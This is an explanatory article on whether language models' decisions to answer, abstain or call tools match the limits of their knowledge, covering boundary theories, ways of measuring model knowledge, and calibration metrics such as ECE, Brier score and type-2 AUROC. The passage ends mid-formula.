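# Can a language model's decisions match the limits of its knowledge? Self-knowledge, calibration and how they are measured

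## What are a model's knowledge boundary and decision boundary?

A large language model is a program that has learned to generate text by training on an enormous amount of existing text. Its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, retain only some of what that text contained. The model can therefore reliably complete some tasks unaided but not others, and the line between them is its *knowledge boundary*. Its *decision boundary* is the line between the cases where it answers by itself and those where it declines or uses an outside tool, such as a search engine. Nothing in how language models work guarantees that the two boundaries match. Researchers who study *self-knowledge*, a model's ability to assess which questions it can answer correctly, are largely investigating whether a good enough self-assessment could make them match.

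OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which announces a test of short factual questions, includes the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A model with a search engine can name a player, answer "I don't know", or search. The right choice depends on whether that model would reliably answer "Wout Weghorst" without searching.

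| | The model answers by itself | The model abstains or searches |
|---|---|---|
| **It can reliably get this right** | Well-founded answer | Needless refusal or needless search |
| **It cannot reliably get this right** | Unfounded answer, usually wrong, occasionally lucky | Justified refusal or justified search |

The two boundaries coincide when every case falls in the top-left or the bottom-right cell. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) sort behaviour into the same four cells in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, but their right-hand column contains only tool calls.

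The rows of the table describe what the model can do reliably, not whether it was right this time. OpenAI's test grades each response as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A "correct" response can come from knowledge or from a lucky guess among the Dutch forwards, and a "not attempted" can be a sensible refusal or an unnecessary one. We therefore can't tell from one grade which cell the model was in.

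### What happens when a model answers, declines or searches

A language model produces all three responses in the same way. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next (the *next-token probabilities*). The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. To compute these probabilities, the model first computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called its *internal activations*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to extract information from the activations, such as whether the model is about to get the question wrong.

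*Abstention* is text that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". A *tool call* is text as well, in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs the search and adds the result to the context, the text the model is working from, and generation continues from there. RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* traces this interleaving of reasoning and tool calls in one stream of tokens to ReAct, a paper of 2022, and describes it as the pattern that every modern agent still uses. (An *agent* is a language model set up to take actions, tool calls included, in pursuit of a task.)

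Language models usually have no separate module that checks whether they know something before they reply. If any such check happens, it happens in the same activations that produce the answer. From outside the model, researchers can obtain a *confidence*, which is any number they treat as the model's probability of being correct. They can compute one from the next-token probabilities (token-probability confidence) or ask the model to state one (verbal confidence), and the two may differ.

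### Knowledge as a set with an edge

*Position* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a theory of how the two boundaries should relate. Several of the 2026 experiments on tool use refer to this theory, which exists in two versions.

The earlier version, posted in June 2025 as *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers*, treats knowledge as a set. K_int is the part of the world's knowledge that a model holds internally, and K_ext is everything else. The knowledge boundary, written ∂K, is the edge of K_int. The decision boundary, ∂D, separates the cases where the agent relies on itself from those where it uses an external tool. The paper's "decision-knowledge alignment principle" is that ∂D should follow ∂K, so the agent should reason by itself about whatever lies inside its knowledge and call a tool for whatever lies outside.

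This is easy to picture but hard to apply, because it isn't obvious what the elements of the set are. A model might produce Weghorst's name when the question mentions the quarter-final and fail when it doesn't, and a long multiplication is hardly a stored item of knowledge. The paper concedes that the boundary is difficult to detect.

### Tasks, estimates and a threshold

The January 2026 version replaces items of knowledge with tasks. For a given model in a given environment, the *internal task set*, Q_int, contains the tasks that the model can complete reliably by reasoning alone. The *world task set*, Q_world, contains all tasks that are solvable in principle with suitable external access. Q_int lies within Q_world, and the knowledge boundary separates it from the remaining tasks, which the model needs some external interaction to complete reliably.

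(Wang and colleagues also count reasoning as a tool, an "internal cognitive tool" that rearranges information the agent already has. Most other researchers keep the bare word "tool" for external ones like search engines and calculators.)

Under this definition, each model has its own boundary. A search that a small model needs may be redundant for a larger one, so no single policy on tool use can suit both. Some tasks lie beyond every model in a given population, and Wang and colleagues identify these as the tasks outside the union of all the models' internal sets. Today's weather is the standard example. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a query that falls on both sides of the boundary, about the capital of France and today's weather there. An agent whose knowledge and decision boundaries match would supply "Paris" from memory and call a weather service for the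 rest.

The account of the decision changed more than the account of knowledge. Q_int is *latent*, meaning it can't be observed directly, so the agent estimates its *internal solvability*, the probability that it would succeed at the task without external tools, given the context so far. If the estimate is at or above a threshold α, between 0 and 1, the agent relies on its own reasoning. Otherwise, it calls a tool. Wang and colleagues stress that this rule only describes how a belief about the knowledge boundary turns into an action, and does not define the boundary itself.

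The 2026 revision gives up the fixed line without explicitly rejecting it, and an appendix on systems of several agents keeps the old phrase about "aligning their decision and knowledge boundaries". But the revision does contain reasons for the change. The most basic is that an agent cannot follow the rule "Call a tool exactly when the task lies outside Q_int" if it cannot observe what Q_int contains. The rule can only be used to judge the agent's decisions from outside.

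The boundary also moves while the agent works. Once the model has searched for the match report and the result naming Weghorst is in its context, the question no longer requires a tool. Wang and colleagues describe a general tendency for relevant context to raise internal solvability, or at least not lower it, as long as the context doesn't mislead the model.

Finally, two agents with the same estimate can act differently because they have different thresholds. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI runs a later edition of the football-question test and adds a short text after each question, beginning "This is a guessing game, not a test", to tell the model that there is no penalty for a wrong guess. The text contains no information about football, so to the extent that it works, it moves the decision boundary outward without moving the knowledge boundary. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduces a test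 that creates the opposite incentive by deducting points for wrong guesses.

Results on that second test show that the two boundaries can be far apart, and that the model that knows the most isn't automatically the best at staying within what it knows. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the model with the most correct answers, at 79%. Two other models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. This rate tracks how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. It presumably knows very little and does well by declining often.

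### The real chance and the estimated one

Wang and colleagues define internal solvability as a probability of success, which is a fact about the model, but then describe it as a belief-like quantity that the agent uses, which could be mistaken. Let p be the real chance that the model succeeds unaided, and let p̂ be its estimate of p. The knowledge boundary depends on p, while the decision boundary of a model that obeys the rule depends on p̂ and α.

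In a hypothetical case where α is 0.8, a model that has a 0.9 chance of answering the Weghorst question correctly but estimates it at 0.6 will search for something it knew. A model that has a 0.3 chance but estimates it at 0.85 will answer confidently and probably name the wrong striker. Both models follow the rule, but their estimates are inaccurate.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the numbers are too high or too low. A model that reported 70% confidence in every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be no use for deciding when to search.

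The definition also gives no numerical threshold for "reliably". A task could count as internal if the model gets it right nine times in ten, or only if it gets it right ninety-nine times in a hundred. Anyone who wants to locate the boundary by experiment has to choose a threshold.

### What became of the alignment principle

The 2026 version restates the principle in terms of *epistemic effort*, the informational work that a task demands of a given agent. Part of the work the agent does by reasoning (E_int) and part by external interaction (E_ext). The authors define E* as the smallest total with which any successful policy gets by, and conclude that

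E_int + E_ext ≥ E*

for every policy that succeeds. This follows from the definition of a minimum, as they acknowledge, so it can't count as a discovery about agents. The paper also gives no unit in which a page of reasoning and a web search could add up to anything. *Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* (2026), the project page for the same paper, goes some way towards mending this with a ratio between the cost of reasoning and the cost of external calls.

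The idea behind the formula is easier to accept than the formula itself. Searching moves a question's difficulty elsewhere without removing it. On this view, an aligned agent reasons where reasoning reduces its uncertainty and uses external tools only where reasoning is insufficient. Whether that "only" is too strict depends on how many resources a search takes and how much harm a mistake does. In either version, the principle is a claim about how agents ought to behave, and no experiment supports it. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) notes that Wang and colleagues do not study the internal representations on which real tool decisions rest.

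### Two ways to miss the line

A decision boundary can fail to match the knowledge boundary in two ways. An agent that overestimates itself answers without a basis, often producing a *hallucination*, a fluent but false statement. An agent that underestimates itself declines questions it could have answered or hands over work it could have done. When the agent has tools, Li and colleagues call these errors *tool underuse* and *tool overuse*, respectively. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* uses the terms "tool bypass" and "over-delegation" for roughly the same pair.

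Checking the answers is not enough to detect both errors, as a simple case from Wang and colleagues shows. Two agents are asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. One looks up both men, the other reasons from what it already knows, and both answer "yes". A grader who sees only the answers gives them the same mark. The project page compares them to two students with perfect scores on the same exam, one of whom took it with the book open.

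Li and colleagues measured this with 398 tasks of a kind that language models can do without help, such as translation and summarisation, while making tools available. Qwen3-max, a model from Alibaba, passed 96% of the tasks. Yet when the researchers asked it which tools each task required, it correctly answered "none" only about 13% of the time, and when they had it do the tasks, it went without tools on about 19% of them. Li and colleagues judged that the tasks needed no tools based on their type, and did not first check that each model could do each one alone, so some of the tool calls counted as needless may have helped.

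A correct answer can also hide the opposite error, because the model may have made a lucky guess. The final answer doesn't show how the model would have done had it made the other choice. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore ran every question under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool compulsory, and with the choice left to the model. They also found cases where a compulsory search made a good unaided answer worse, so a needless call can harm the answer as well as waste time and money.

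### What "self-aware" means in this research

Li and colleagues define "self-awareness capability" as an agent's ability to distinguish what it can solve internally from what requires external tools, and to act accordingly. That is a grand term for a functional definition. A model meets or fails it through its outputs, and meeting it implies nothing about consciousness. The definition also combines two abilities, assessing and acting. A model can have one without the other, so it is clearer to reserve "self-aware" for the assessment.

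Psychologists use the word *metacognition* for the combination of monitoring one's own knowledge and using the result to control what one does. For example, a student is monitoring when she notices that she is weak on a chapter, and exercising control when she rereads it before the exam. In people, metacognition also comes with experiences, such as the feeling of knowing a name one can't quite recall, but the functional sense of the word doesn't require them. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of the word as applied to language models. Some researchers use it for any routine in which a model reviews and revises its draft, which has little to do with knowing what one knows.

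### Three questions in one

A model's decision boundary can match its knowledge boundary only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

A model's knowledge boundary may not be definite. The theory places each task either inside or outside a set, but a model's chance of success can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and can change with the wording. Cheng and colleagues count a question as within a model's abilities if the model answers it correctly in all ten unaided attempts, and they note that changing the number of attempts would make the criterion stricter or looser. If every such boundary is partly arbitrary, then a model whose decisions match it perfectly is matching a convention that the experimenter helped set.

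How well the model estimates the boundary depends on how well calibrated p̂ is, how well it separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and whether it reflects the model's own abilities or only how hard a question looks.

A model can correctly estimate whether it needs a tool and still not act on that estimate. Li and colleagues found this in the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it replies. On 42% of the tasks that needed no tool, the model correctly judged that none was necessary when asked, but called one anyway when left to do the task. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also describes probes that predict whether a task requires a tool, using the activations of six models before they generate any text. Given one task that required a tool and one that didn't, the probes ranked the pair correctly between 89% and 96% of the time. The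 activations contained this information even in cases where the model's output did not express it.

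## How can we find out what a model knows?

To judge whether a model's decisions match its knowledge, researchers first need a standard for what the model knows. Nobody has a list of the facts that a model retained from its training, so researchers have to infer them from its answers or its activations, and they can't check the result against the truth. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) cites the lack of such a check as a reason why assessing a model's knowledge remains an open problem.

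### One label for every model

The simplest standard is a fixed label for each task. A person or a strong language model reads the task and decides whether it requires a tool. This works for clear cases, such as checking today's weather, which requires a tool, or paraphrasing a paragraph, which doesn't. In less clear cases, the right label may depend on the model. Cheng and colleagues gave the same 4,000 arithmetic problems to four fairly small models without a calculator. By their criterion, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. Any single set of labels would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two models on more than a third of the problems.

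Fixed labels are safer for very obscure facts. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, asked five models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English. Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. For pairs of models from different families, 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one model did not know were unknown to both, while only 16% to 61% of the facts that at least one knew were known to both. Much of the overlap in unknown facts would occur by chance because each model lacked most of the facts, but the overlap exceeded chance for every pair. If one model needs to look up such a fact, another probably does too, though a model may well not know a fact that another knows.

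Questions that nobody can answer have the most clear-cut fixed label, because declining is the right response for every model. Researchers therefore don't have to find out what a particular model knows. Early research on self-knowledge relied on these questions, and the best-known collection is SelfAware (Yin et al., 2023).

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes "model-agnostic unknown" knowledge, which no human has, from "model-specific unknown" knowledge, which humans have but a given model lacks. Unanswerable questions test only for the first kind. A model could learn to recognise and decline questions like those about the meaning of life, yet still confidently give the wrong name when asked about a Dutch striker. "Unanswerable" labels can also go out of date, since a question about an open scientific problem becomes answerable once someone solves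 it.

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) object that such datasets impose human ideas of what is feasible, so they let models decide instead. Each of five models wrote hundreds of tasks that it considered feasible and hundreds that it considered infeasible, and later had to attempt or decline 800 of them. Even the most consistent models reached the same verdict for the same reason only 80% of the time, so the models' judgments of their own limits are unstable. The test doesn't measure whether those judgments are correct, because a model that misjudged its abilities in the same way both times would get a perfect score.

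### Correct in all ten runs

Labelling questions for a particular model requires repeated trials, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. The *temperature* setting controls how much randomness there is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token (*greedy decoding*), while higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. Cheng and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and required ten correct answers out of ten. They argue for this strict rule on the grounds that a model that only sometimes gets a question right could still benefit from a tool.

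If the runs are independent and the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the question passes with probability p^10. At p = 0.9, this is about 0.35, so a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten usually falls outside its measured boundary. At p = 0.99, the probability of passing is about 0.90. Some questions that the model answers less reliably also pass, including about one in twenty at p = 0.74.

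Other rules give very different results. Aijaz and colleagues took eight answers to each question and counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the usable answers were correct, or six out of eight if all were usable. The table shows the probability that a question counts as known under each rule.

| Real chance of a correct answer | All 5 correct | All 10 correct (Cheng and colleagues) | All 15 correct | At least 6 of 8 correct (Aijaz and colleagues) |
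|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.14 |

A question the model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly is probably outside the boundary by the ten-run rule and almost certainly inside it by the six-of-eight rule, because the two rules set different standards for "reliably".

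Cheng and colleagues tested how the number of runs and the temperature affected their results. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a tool rose from 26% with five runs to 32% with ten and 35% with fifteen. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.9 had a smaller effect on arithmetic (from 30% to 33%) and almost none on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. There is no natural number of runs to stop at, because a model with even a slight chance of error on a question will eventually get it wrong if it answers enough times.

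The labels are also noisy, especially the middle one. Aijaz and colleagues call a fact "weak" if the model gets it right at least 25% but less than 75% of the time, and "unknown" below that. When they sampled new answers from one model for 5,004 facts, about 99% of the unknown facts and 93% of the known ones kept their label, but only 60% of the weak ones did.

### Degrees of knowledge

Researchers can also record degrees of knowledge instead of just dividing facts into known and unknown. Gekhman and colleagues did this to study whether training a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate. They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each question using ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer and sixteen sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into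 four categories.

| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is correct with all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is correct with some of the prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never correct, but at least one of the other answers is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% |

The capital of Toledo District, in Belize, is a MaybeKnown case because the model's greedy answer was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. The model knows 24% of the answers if knowing requires being right with every prompt, and 64% if one correct answer in 170 is enough.

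The categories predict how often the model answers correctly. After further training on separate questions from the MaybeKnown category, it correctly answered 98% of HighlyKnown test questions, 70% of MaybeKnown ones, 12% of WeaklyKnown ones and 1% of Unknown ones. But calling WeaklyKnown facts "known" is of little use to someone who wants an answer, since the model got only 12% of those questions right.

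*Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes an "uncertain region" between known and unknown. To find the questions in this region, they sample a model's answers and measure either the share that are correct or how far the answers agree with each other. Measuring agreement requires no answer key, but it can't serve as the standard for what a model knows, because a model may name the same wrong striker every time.

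Even with an answer key, researchers have to decide which answers count as a match. Aijaz and colleagues use a program that looks for the expected name in the model's answer. When they added alternative forms of the names to the key in a pilot, the number of facts that counted as known in English rose from 6 to 30 out of 200, although the model had not changed.

### Different ways of asking

The PaLM 2 results show that the worked examples in a prompt can change the answer. The wording of the question might matter too, and two definitions from 2024 are meant to account for this. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a fact inside the boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one wording. The survey distinguishes two boundaries. A fact is within the *outward* boundary if the model's probability of giving the correct answer exceeds a threshold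 for every tested wording. It is within the *parametric* boundary if the probability exceeds the threshold for at least one possible wording.

Both the parametric boundary and the outward boundary are hard to determine. Testing can never show that a fact lies outside the parametric boundary, because another wording might succeed even if every wording tried so far has failed. The outward boundary depends on how many wordings the testers try, since each added wording can only remove facts from it.

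*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) applies a lenient and a strict test to the same 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as *encoded* if more than half of the model's gradable answers are right on at least one of two tasks that supply the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. It counts as *known* only if the model meets the same threshold on each of four questions asked without that text. Two of the questions follow the direction of the original text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

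The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34%. So the same model knows nearly all the facts or about 70% of them, depending on the test. The higher figure may somewhat overstate what the models know, because a passage of about a hundred words gives many hints, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess.

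Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, but these compared overall distributions of scores, so rewording could still have changed whether a model got an individual fact right. Reversing the direction of the questions lowered recall, from 83% to 74% of encoded facts for GPT-5. This drop disappeared with multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but had trouble producing the answer.

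### Answers a model holds but doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that doesn't show up in a model's answers at all. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Take every pair of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer b to a question q, and let S be some method of using the model to score an answer. The model's knowledge according to S is

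K = (number of pairs where S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs).

In one example, the model Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of two correct candidate answers with each of four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Scoring the answers by how likely the model was to generate them ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and using the probability it gave to "True", did so in five. A probe reading the model's activations did so in all eight, even though the model never produced the expected answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

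Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe found an average of 40% more knowledge than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that models of this size (7 to 9 billion parameters) store more than they can output. But the researchers had to add the missing answers to the list themselves, and an agent deciding whether to search has no such list. For that decision, the Volvo question is outside the model's knowledge boundary, even if the model's activations encode the answer.

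Aijaz and colleagues argue that their models lack most of the facts labelled unknown, because for 91% to 98% of these facts no correct answer appeared in eight attempts. This result can't rule out knowledge that would stay hidden even after 1,000 attempts. They add that whether knowledge is missing or hidden makes no difference in practice, which is fair as long as the model has no other way to reach the answer.

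### A boundary that moves during the task

Another way is to let the model reason before it answers. Many current models can first generate text that developers call *thinking*. This can help even when a question has no steps to work through, such as who scored a goal.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three models with thinking switched on and off. They used *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. This measure is much more lenient than the ten-run rule. When k is 10, a question that the model gets wrong nine times out of ten still passes with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

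Part of the benefit doesn't depend on what the model writes. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26%, compared with 21% without thinking, apparently because the extra tokens allow more computation. The rest of the benefit comes largely from recalling related facts, which makes the answer easier to retrieve. When the model gets these facts wrong, its final answer is also more likely to be wrong.

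Thinking helps much more with some facts than with others. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, it let the GPT-5 and Gemini models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't directly recall, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. With the obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia, it raised the share that one model knew in Arabic only from 6.5% to 9%. These results are consistent if thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored, and if the smaller models stored little about such obscure subjects.

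Context can also reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly. The survey cites experiments in which irrelevant details made models less accurate, and others in which models abandoned correct answers when someone argued persuasively for false ones.

The measured boundary of a model's knowledge depends on the prompt, the temperature, the number of attempts, the pass mark, the grader and whether the model can think first. To test whether decisions match knowledge, researchers should measure the knowledge under conditions close to those in which the model makes the decision. Cheng and colleagues measured ability at a temperature of 0.7 but recorded tool decisions with greedy decoding. This probably did little harm, because temperature had only a small effect. Letting the model think in one condition but not the other could distort the results much more. If a model can answer a question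 only after thinking, but has to decide whether to search before it thinks, a label based on its best performance will make a sensible search look unnecessary.

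## How is the calibration of self-knowledge measured?

Researchers use repeated trials to estimate p, the real chance that a model answers a question correctly. To measure self-knowledge, they also need the model's own estimate, p̂. They can't observe p̂ directly, so they obtain a confidence as a stand-in and compare it with the model's right and wrong answers over many questions. They can do each step in several ways, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two models.

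### Where the confidence comes from

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which here corresponds to about 0.71 per token. Both numbers depend partly on how the answer is worded. A model might split its probability between "Weghorst", "Wout Weghorst" and "It was Wout Weghorst", so no single version looks likely even though they all name the same player. Cacioli describes the average as a measure of fluency, but found that answers with higher averages were more often right.

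Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoid the wording problem by turning the judgment into a choice between two options. After the model answers, they show it the question and its proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its confidence, which they call P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It became more useful when the prompt also contained several other answers the model had generated to the same question.

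Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so researchers ask the models to state their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) have the model answer and then give its confidence as an integer, usually from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). Models use very little of this scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 for 68% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. For each of six models, the three most common numbers made up at least 78% of the responses. All seven models they compared gave more informative confidences on a scale of 0 to 20 than on a scale of 0 to 100.

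Agreement among repeated answers to the same question can also serve as a confidence. Researchers sort the answers into groups with the same meaning, which removes the wording problem, and compute the *semantic entropy*,

−Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If seven answers out of ten name Weghorst, two name Memphis Depay and one names Cody Gakpo, the entropy is 0.80 (using natural logarithms). Ten different names would give 2.30, and ten identical names would give 0, whether or not the name is right. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, call a model "stably wrong" when it keeps giving the same wrong answer, and they found many such cases when they asked Llama-3-8B trivia questions.

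Researchers with access to a model's activations can also use a probe to get a confidence. Kadavath and colleagues did something similar by adding a small output layer to their model. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the layer, together with the rest of the model, to predict the share that were correct. They call its output P(IK), for the probability that "I know". A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information when it decides whether to answer.

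These methods can give different numbers for the same answer, so a finding that a model is overconfident applies only to the method used to measure its confidence. For example, a model could state 95% confidence after every answer while its token probabilities are higher for answers that are more likely to be correct.

### Before or after the answer

An agent deciding whether to search needs a confidence estimate before it answers. P(IK) can provide one because it depends only on the question. P(True) and semantic entropy require at least one answer, and Dai and Wang also ask for confidence after the answer.

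Kadavath and colleagues point out that the timing also changes what the model has to judge. Before answering, it has to judge its own ability (can it name the player?), whereas afterwards it has to judge a fact about the world (was the player Weghorst?). A model that can see its own answer has more information, but it also tends to rate its own answers as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

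The timing of the confidence measurement matters more for problems that require reasoning. People can often tell at once whether they know a name, but they may have to try a problem to find out whether they can solve it, so low confidence before an attempt may be reasonable even if the attempt succeeds. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, warn that using the same test for recall and reasoning tasks can confuse self-knowledge with the reasoning itself.

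### Calibration in two invented models

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A gives 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 48 of them right, and it gives 50% confidence on the other 40 and gets 12 of them right. Model B gives 60% confidence on every question.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value c,

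P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

A *reliability diagram* shows how close a model comes to this. The horizontal axis is confidence and the vertical axis is the share of correct answers, so perfect calibration is a diagonal line. Model A has one point at 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and another at 50% confidence and 30% accuracy. Both points are below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident. Model B has a single point, which is exactly on the diagonal.

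The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Model A's ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. Model B's is 0, the best possible result.

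But Model B's confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of its 100 answers to check. Model A's numbers are too high, but they can be used to find a group of 40 answers that are mostly wrong. Cacioli uses a similar pair of models to argue that ECE can give the better score to the wrong model. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still have no self-knowledge about individual questions.

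### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For Model A, the 48 right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the 12 wrong ones at 90% contribute 0.81 each, and the 40 answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each. The total for the 100 answers is 20.2, so the score is 0.202. Model B's score is 0.24, so Model A is better by this measure.

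The reason becomes clear when we split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it resembles ECE and should be low. *Resolution* is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence level and the model's overall accuracy. It should be high, which means that the confidence levels separate questions the model tends to get right from ones it tends to get wrong. *Uncertainty* is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, and does not depend on the confidences.

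| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.202 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Model A loses 0.022 through overconfidence but gains 0.060 by separating its answers into a better group and a worse one.

The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. If the model believes that it has a chance p of being right and reports q, the score it should expect is

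p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when q = p. Some plausible rules lack this property. If we averaged the absolute difference rather than the squared difference, a model that believed it had a 60% chance of being right would do best by reporting 100%. Developers who used such an improper rule as a training target would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

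Another proper scoring rule is *log loss*, where the penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Model A also does better on this rule, with a loss of 0.604 against 0.673, but a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the total infinite.

The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between models or tests with different accuracy. A model that gets 5 of 100 questions right and always gives 5% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475. This score is far better than Model A's, although the model's confidence is as uninformative as Model B's. Kadavath and colleagues noticed this in programming tests, where their small models could easily get a good Brier score because they almost always failed.

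### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Other measures depend only on discrimination, not on the overall level of confidence. They have "type 2" in their names because psychologists call the answer to a question a *type-1* judgment and the assessment of that answer a *type-2* judgment.

The *type-2 AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Model A has 60 right and 40 wrong answers, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 28 = 1,344 pairs, and the two tie in 912. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,344 + 456) / 2,400 = 0.75. Every pair is a tie for Model B, so its AUROC is 0.5.

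The measure of hidden knowledge by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues also counts pairs, but each pair contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Type-2 AUROC usually compares answers to different questions, so it shows whether a model can tell which questions it gets right.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as a confidence threshold moves. The *hit rate* is the share of right answers with a confidence above the threshold, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong answers above it. With a threshold between 50% and 90%, Model A has a hit rate of 48/60 = 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 12/40 = 0.3.

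*d'type2* (pronounced "d-prime type 2") turns one such pair of rates into a distance:

d'type2 = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate).

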